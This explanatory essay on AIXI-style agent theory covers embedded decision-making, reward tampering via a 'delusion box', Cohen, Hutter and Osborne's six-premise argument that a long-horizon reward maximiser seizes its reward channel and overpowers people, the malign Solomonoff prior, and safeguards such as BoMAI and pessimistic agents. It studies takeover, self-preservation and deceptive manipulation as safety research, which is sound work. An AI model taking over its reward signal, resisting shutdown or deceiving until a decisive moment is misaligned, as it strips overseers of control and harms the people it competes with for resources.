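### Meeting a copy

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* bases an agent on joint prediction of its own actions and percepts. The agent's hypotheses are *universes*, which generate both. It updates its beliefs on both, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward given that it takes that action. Philosophers call this *evidential decision theory*. AIXI follows *causal decision theory*, under which an agent considers only what its action would cause.

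The two theories differ on a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its opponent's choice as independent of its own, and expects cooperation with probability $q$, expects $2q$ from cooperating and $2q+1$ from defecting, so it always defects. An embedded agent that knows it faces a copy expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

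The embedded agent can cooperate without being certain that it faces a copy. Suppose it gives probability 0.8 to facing a copy and 0.2 to facing a stranger who cooperates half the time, and its own choice does not change these probabilities. The expected payoff is $0.8\times2+0.2\times1=1.8$ for cooperating and $0.8\times1+0.2\times2=1.2$ for defecting. With these payoffs, the agent cooperates whenever the probability of a copy is above one half.

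Solomonoff's prior links an agent's beliefs about itself to its beliefs about others. If describing one agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated agents in a universe takes 2,000, while describing two copies takes little more than 1,000. The link can also improve prediction. Suppose a policy and an environment each have weight 1/8, but the universe that combines them has weight 1/16. An agent with separate beliefs about the two would give the combination weight 1/64, so the limit on its total log loss in that universe would be 6 bits instead of 4. Actual losses may differ by less than these limits do, but on average over the prior, linked beliefs never predict worse than separate ones.

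The framework satisfies the grain-of-truth condition by extending reflective oracles or by using a *reflective universal inductor*, a predictor that can be consulted by the programs it considers as hypotheses. When the condition holds, the agents' predictions converge to the truth, and each agent's strategy approaches a best reply to its beliefs, including its beliefs about similarity. This makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

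An agent may, however, see similarities that do not exist. If the opponent is a stranger who always defects, the agent that assigns probability 0.8 to facing a copy cooperates and gets nothing. Repeated play would correct the mistake, but in a single round the agent has only its prior to rely on. Ortega's agent avoids this error because it never treats its actions as evidence, but for the same reason it cannot use its own choice to predict what a genuine copy will do.

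An embedded agent also has trouble evaluating actions that it is almost sure it won't take. Suppose it gives probability 0.999 to a universe in which it always presses the left button and gets a reward of 0.6, and 0.001 to one in which it presses buttons at random and both give an average reward of 0.5. Because it never presses the right button in the likely universe, it can estimate that button's reward only from the unlikely one. It therefore expects 0.5 from the right button, presses left and never discovers that the right button's actual reward is 1.

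The framework can help with the falling weight, depending on how the agent plans, because a universe can specify that the robot will press buttons at random after the blow. The version that optimises all its future actions ignores its self-predictions, so it still values the bonus at 105. Another version chooses only its next action and uses its self-predictions for the rest. If it has learned from milder blows what such damage does, it values the bonus at about 15 and refuses it.

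### An agent smaller than its world

Lewandowski and colleagues represent an agent with limited capacity as a finite region inside an environment that can run any program. One such environment is John Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours.

An agent needs the colours of 9 cells to predict one cell a single step ahead, 25 cells to predict it two steps ahead, and 40,401 cells to predict it 100 steps ahead, unless the pattern allows a shortcut. A larger agent can look further ahead, but it is always smaller than the grid that contains it.

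Lewandowski and colleagues replace reward with *interactivity*, which is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past experience. They prove that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity and that an agent that stops learning does worse than it could. In their experiments, deep nonlinear networks struggled to keep interactivity high, while larger deep linear networks did better. This tests continual learning under limited capacity but does not show how a small agent should pursue a goal such as winning a game.

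### Repairing AIXI or replacing it

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant argued in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that solving these problems requires new foundations. An embedded agent has no fixed boundary that actions and percepts cross. It is too small to hold an exact model of the world, it can modify itself, and its parts may work against one another. If its decision is a fact about the world, it is also unclear what it means to ask what would happen if the agent decided differently. The left and right buttons are a simple example of this difficulty.

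Wyeth believes that small changes to AIXI may be enough to handle embeddedness. He argues that humans survived for thousands of years while believing that mind and body were separate, and that standard language model training doesn't address embeddedness either. An agent could also treat its own computations as actions and observe their results, and so learn something about its own thinking. Wyeth first presented this case as a rebuttal of nearly all criticisms of AIXI, but later withdrew that description as greatly overstated. He now considers many of the criticisms roughly correct but too informal, and accepts that AIXI does not model self-improvement.

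The results on other agents support Wyeth. Reflective oracles solved a problem that game theorists had been unable to solve for two decades, while keeping AIXI's Bayesian mixture and its planning. *From AGI to ASI* also credits the work on embedded agents with extending the theory to worlds that contain other universal agents. The case for repair is much weaker for agents smaller than their world. Such an agent must decide what to compute and what to forget, but the oracle-based repairs give it more computing power than any real machine has. Wyeth and Hutter call the need for unlimited computation the main limitation of reflective AIXI.

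## What the theory predicts about reward, manipulation and safety

AIXI's formula takes a reward from every percept but does not specify where the reward comes from. In a physical machine, it comes from a sensor, a program or a person at a keyboard, and an agent that can act on the world may be able to affect these too.

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 0.8 per cycle by doing its task. It could instead spend 50 cycles gaining control of the keyboard and then give itself 1 per cycle. The attempt has a 10 per cent chance of failing, in which case the operators shut the agent down and it earns nothing. With $m$ cycles left, the expected reward is $0.8m$ for the task and $0.9(m-50)$ for the attempt. Over 100 cycles, the task yields 80 and the attempt 45. Over 1,000 cycles, the task yields 800 and the attempt 855. The attempt has the higher expected reward when more than 450 cycles remain.

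Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) argue in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* that AIXI would take permanent control of its own reward if some policy made that possible. One of AIXI's hypotheses is that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. This hypothesis is true, so it will probably come to dominate the mixture, and AIXI would then find the policy and follow it. Cohen and colleagues regard this as correct behaviour for a reward maximiser, so more careful programming would not remove it.

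Designers already know a milder problem, *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well in a way they did not intend. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) write in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most known cases have been harmless and that designers could usually fix the objective. They argue that these harmless failures are not a safe guide to more capable systems, and give formal conditions under which pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes leads to catastrophe.

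### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied the simplest form of the shortcut. They placed a *delusion box* between the world and the agent's senses. One part of each action affects the world as usual, and the other part is a small program that the box applies to the next observation before the agent receives it. At first the box passes observations through unchanged.

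They compared four agents that plan as AIXI does but maximise different things.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in its observations | Sets its reward to 1 for good |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, judged by its observations | Produces the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Makes its observations predictable |
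| Knowledge-seeking | The number of possible environments it rules out | Does not use it consistently |

The first agent starts using the box, at the latest, when its probability that the box exists exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the reward it expects without the box. This threshold is about 67 per cent if the agent expects 0.5 and 91 per cent if it expects 0.9. The goal-seeking agent needs much less evidence. Its payoff halves with every step of delay, so if the box can fake success in three steps and the real work takes ten, a probability of $2^{-7}$, or less than 1 per cent, is enough.

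The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from observations it wrote itself, because they contain no information about the environment behind the box. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version that already knows its environment, and expect the learning version to behave similarly. They conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for general AI. But it ignores the box only because it seeks nothing except information, so it would do useful work only when the work taught it something, and it might run destructive experiments to learn from them.

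Ring and Orseau then let the environment overwrite the agent's program. A reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box receives the maximum reward as long as its program stays intact. They therefore argue that, in a simplified case, its best behaviour is identical to that of an agent whose only aim is to survive. It can still watch for danger, because it has to falsify only the reward. The prediction-seeking agent must falsify everything it observes, so it makes prediction errors whenever it looks at the real world. Most of these arguments are informal, as Ring and Orseau acknowledge.

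Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, classify the delusion box as tampering with the input to a reward function, which differs from rewriting the function itself. One proposed remedy is to define utility on the agent's model of the world, so that the agent gains nothing from observations it knows to be false. Hibbard defends this approach in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. He accepts that it requires an accurate model, but argues that an inaccurate one causes simpler accidents anyway, as when someone mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. A harder problem is that the designers must identify what they value within a model that the agent has learned for itself.

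### From a magic box to a takeover

Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne give a longer argument in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), which Cohen explains in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The argument starts with a hypothetical magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is, which sets aside the difficulty of judging outcomes. A camera films the box, a program reads the number, and the agent receives it as its reward.

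Two hypotheses explain all the agent's past rewards equally well. On the *distal* hypothesis, the reward equals the number on the box. On the *proximal* hypothesis, it equals the number the camera sees. An agent that believed the first would try to improve the world, while an agent that believed the second would try to control the camera. The argument has six premises:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
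2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs a test when the information is worth the cost.
3. Its prior does not heavily favour the distal hypothesis.
4. A test is cheap.
5. An agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably gain lasting control of its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat weaker opponents, including people, if winning is possible.

The first four premises imply that the agent will run a test, for example by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Even a small doubt can justify this. Suppose the agent gives the proximal hypothesis a probability of 1 per cent, controlling the camera would raise its reward from 0.8 to 1 per cycle, and running the test means losing one cycle's reward. The expected gain is 0.002 per remaining cycle, so the test is worth running if more than 400 cycles remain. The test shows that the proximal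 hypothesis is right.

The last two premises imply that this discovery leads to conflict with people. More protection for the camera would always make the reward slightly more certain, and the agent has no other use for its resources. Cohen's example is a defence against comets. People would need some of the same energy to grow food, and by premise 6 they would lose the contest. Partial control would be a bad plan, since people would notice and switch the agent off. Cohen therefore doubts that the argument applies to agents too weak to take over, so good behaviour by such agents is little evidence against it.

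Whether premise 3 holds depends on the task. A program that has only seen chessboards would need a much longer hypothesis to describe a computer on Earth that scores its games, so it might never consider that hypothesis. An agent that works with computers and cameras every day already needs most of that description to explain what it observes.

Training the agent on counterexamples is of limited help. Its operators could hold the paper up to the camera themselves and press a button meaning "this reward does not count". The proximal hypothesis then becomes "the number the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which still fits all the data. Enough complications of this kind might make the hypothesis too complex for the agent to consider, and Cohen would like to see research on that.

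Using other advanced agents to guard the agent fails if the guards also maximise a reward. The strongest agent could offer to secure the maximum reward for all of them, and the others would have no reason to refuse.

### Reward as a training signal

The argument is about agents that pursue reward, but developers mostly use reward to shape behaviour. They typically train a network to predict text, then score its answers or its work on fairly short tasks, and adjust its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Alex Turner's essay "Reward is not the optimization target" challenges the assumption that the resulting system pursues reward. Hear This Idea illustrates the point with dog breeding. A breeder who always breeds from the best performer in the litter may get obedient dogs that don't know their performance is being judged.

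Cohen answers with the example of a system that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must work out from the first few rounds what raises the score. It is then maximising the score, whatever deeper motive we attribute to it. The argument is convincing for systems that must learn new goals from feedback as they work. It is less convincing for a system that learned in training what its users want and receives no reward afterwards. Such a system could not run the test with the paper, because without further rewards the two hypotheses never make different predictions.

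Short episodes also weaken the argument. If the agent at the keyboard cared only about the next 100 cycles, it would do its task, though with 1,000 cycles it would try to seize the keyboard. Cohen agrees that premise 4 can fail for short-sighted agents, because a test uses up more of the time they care about. But this protection works only if episodes are short compared with the time it takes to seize the reward, and many valuable jobs are long.

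The formalism also has no role for the person who chooses the rewards. AIXI treats rewards as a fact about its environment, whereas developers choose them to convey what they want and change them when a system learns the wrong thing. Developers also have a commercial reason to keep the training methods that convey their wishes well. The six premises therefore make a serious case against building a long-lived agent that keeps learning from reward, but they do not establish that today's training methods lead to one.

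### A short-sighted agent in a sealed room

Short episodes can also be a deliberate safeguard. In their 2021 paper, Cohen and colleagues designed a variant of AIXI called BoMAI, for "Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence". It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who gives the rewards. When the operator leaves the room, the episode ends. BoMAI maximises only the current episode's reward. That reward is fixed before BoMAI can affect the outside world, so gaining power there would not increase it.

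Like the Mentee agent, BoMAI leaves exploration to a human mentor and learns to earn at least as much reward as the mentor does. The mentor takes over for whole episodes, with a probability proportional to the information BoMAI expects to gain, up to a maximum of 1. BoMAI starts with finite uncertainty, so it can learn only a finite amount. Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the squares of the handover probabilities have a finite expected sum. With probability 1, the chance of a handover therefore exceeds 10 per cent in only finitely many episodes.

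BoMAI could still wrongly believe that events outside the room affect its reward, so Cohen and colleagues use a prior that penalises hypotheses for the memory they need. Under a further assumption, which they probed with experiments, they prove that BoMAI eventually learns that changing the outside world does not help it. The guarantee does not cover the period before then. BoMAI also has to simulate whole worlds, so it is no more practical than AIXI, and it cannot do any job that requires acting outside the room during an episode.

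### Reasoners inside short programs

Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that the universal prior itself could be a source of manipulation. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) expanded the argument with examples. The argument concerns programs that simulate an entire universe, and it depends on four premises.

First, the prior penalises a program's length but not its running time, so a short program can specify simple laws of physics and run them for billions of years. Second, some of these simulated universes produce intelligent beings who can work out which part of their universe the program reads its output from and take control of it. Third, some of these beings want to influence other worlds where someone bases decisions on the prior. They could do this by reproducing that person's data correctly until an important moment and then changing the output. Fourth, programs of this kind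 have enough weight to affect the prediction.

The fourth premise could hold even though the true explanation of the data seems simpler, because that explanation must specify both the laws of physics and the place in the universe where the data appear. Suppose this takes 500 bits. Specifying the other universe and its output might take 450 bits, and its inhabitants might consider about a trillion data streams worth imitating. Picking out one of them adds 40 bits, for a total of 490, so the manipulators' explanation would have about 1,000 times the weight of the true one. These figures are invented, and if the manipulators' explanation took 60 bits more, the true one would have $2^{50}$ times the weight.

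The convergence theorem limits the number of wrong guesses, to at most 500 if the true source is a 500-bit program with no randomness. But it does not limit when they occur, and the manipulators would save them for the decisions that matter most. An agent such as AIXI might also never discover a mistake, because a false threat can stop it from testing an action, as happens with the dogmatic prior.

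In a second reply, *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the blogger nostalgebraist doubts that the manipulators could understand the prior well enough to control it without the enormous computing power needed to use it. A commenter answers that algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency, so a large gap between the power needed to understand the prior and the power needed to use it would be normal. Another commenter, on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, expects the argument to fail once someone tries to formalise it, and points out that any real machine would use an approximation of the prior, to which the argument may not apply.

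Wyeth, who wrote the 2025 post with that title, used to reject the argument but now finds it plausible, with many reservations. His reason is that we know anything making predictions about our universe is part of it, but Solomonoff's prior does not include the assumption that it is being calculated by a computer in the world. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* holds that a more general argument can reach the same conclusion without Solomonoff induction.

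LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* lists posts on the question from 2018 to 2025, but the answer still depends on program lengths that nobody can calculate. The problem poses little direct threat to present language models, which do far too little computation per prediction to simulate a civilisation. But they can still face a weaker form of it, since hypotheses that agree about everything so far can disagree about an important decision.

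### Pessimistic agents

An agent can treat such disagreement as a reason for caution. Cohen and Hutter proposed a way to do this in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent ranks its models of the world by current weight and collects the most probable ones until their combined weight exceeds a threshold $\beta$. It then judges every policy by the worst value that any model in this set $\mathcal M_\beta$ gives it:

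$$\pi_\beta=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M_\beta}V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

In the earlier trap example, the safe action earns 0.5 per cycle, while the risky one earns 1 in environment A and leads to 0 for ever in B. If A now has weight 0.9 and B has 0.1, an ordinary Bayesian agent values the risky action at 0.9 and takes it, with a 10 per cent chance of earning 0 for ever. A pessimistic agent with $\beta=0.95$ must include both environments, so it values the risky action at 0 and takes the safe one. With $\beta=0.8$ it would consider only A and take the risky action.

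Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent can defer to a mentor, with much the same long-run guarantee as Mentee. Cohen and Hutter's main safety result is about *unprecedented* events, those that have never happened in the agent's history. Given an assumption about the agent's models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids causing such events with a probability as close to 1 as the designers choose, and the designers do not need to list the dangers in advance.

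This could also make premise 2 of the takeover argument false, because the agent would not run a risky test just to gain information. Cohen says in the interview that he designed an agent for which this premise fails, but he expects normal progress to produce agents that satisfy it unless someone sets out to build a different kind.

However, the agent may avoid good surprises as well as bad ones. Like Mentee, it can keep choosing the safe action forever in environment A if its mentor always does. It also depends on the mentor's judgement, since a disaster that the mentor causes is no longer unprecedented. The agent in the theorem requires unlimited computation, as AIXI does. Cohen was working on a practical version at the time of the interview, but had trouble making its model of the world both efficient and accurate.

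### AIXI Labs

In 2026, some of the theory's main researchers founded AIXI Labs, a non-profit in London, to apply the theory to AI safety. Its core team is Wyeth as executive director, Hutter as research director and Ebtekar as founding research scientist. The organisation plans to derive risk factors for loss of control, such as deception and power-seeking, from variants of AIXI, then test for them in agents built on language models. It also intends to adapt safeguards from the theory, with Cohen's cautious agents as a main inspiration, and to report where those safeguards fail.

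The founders believe that agents which keep learning from reward over long horizons converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. When they announced the organisation, they acknowledged that this claim still needs to be made rigorous, and that they are unsure what path the convergence takes and how close it comes. Wyeth's fallback position is to treat AIXI provisionally as the simplest model rich enough to capture the problem of aligning a superintelligence. This position does not require real systems to resemble AIXI closely.

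The convergence claim combines two ideas that need separate evidence. The first is that powerful agents will become more like AIXI in their ability to earn reward in unfamiliar environments, and the second is that they will adopt reward as their goal. The first may be true without the second, and the takeover argument depends on the second. One useful experiment would give otherwise similar agents longer and longer horizons and a harmless way to alter their own reward. If the theory is a good guide, they should start altering it once the horizon is long enough for the gain to outweigh what they give up to do so. If they understand the opportunity and still do the task at every horizon length, that would count against the founders' claim.
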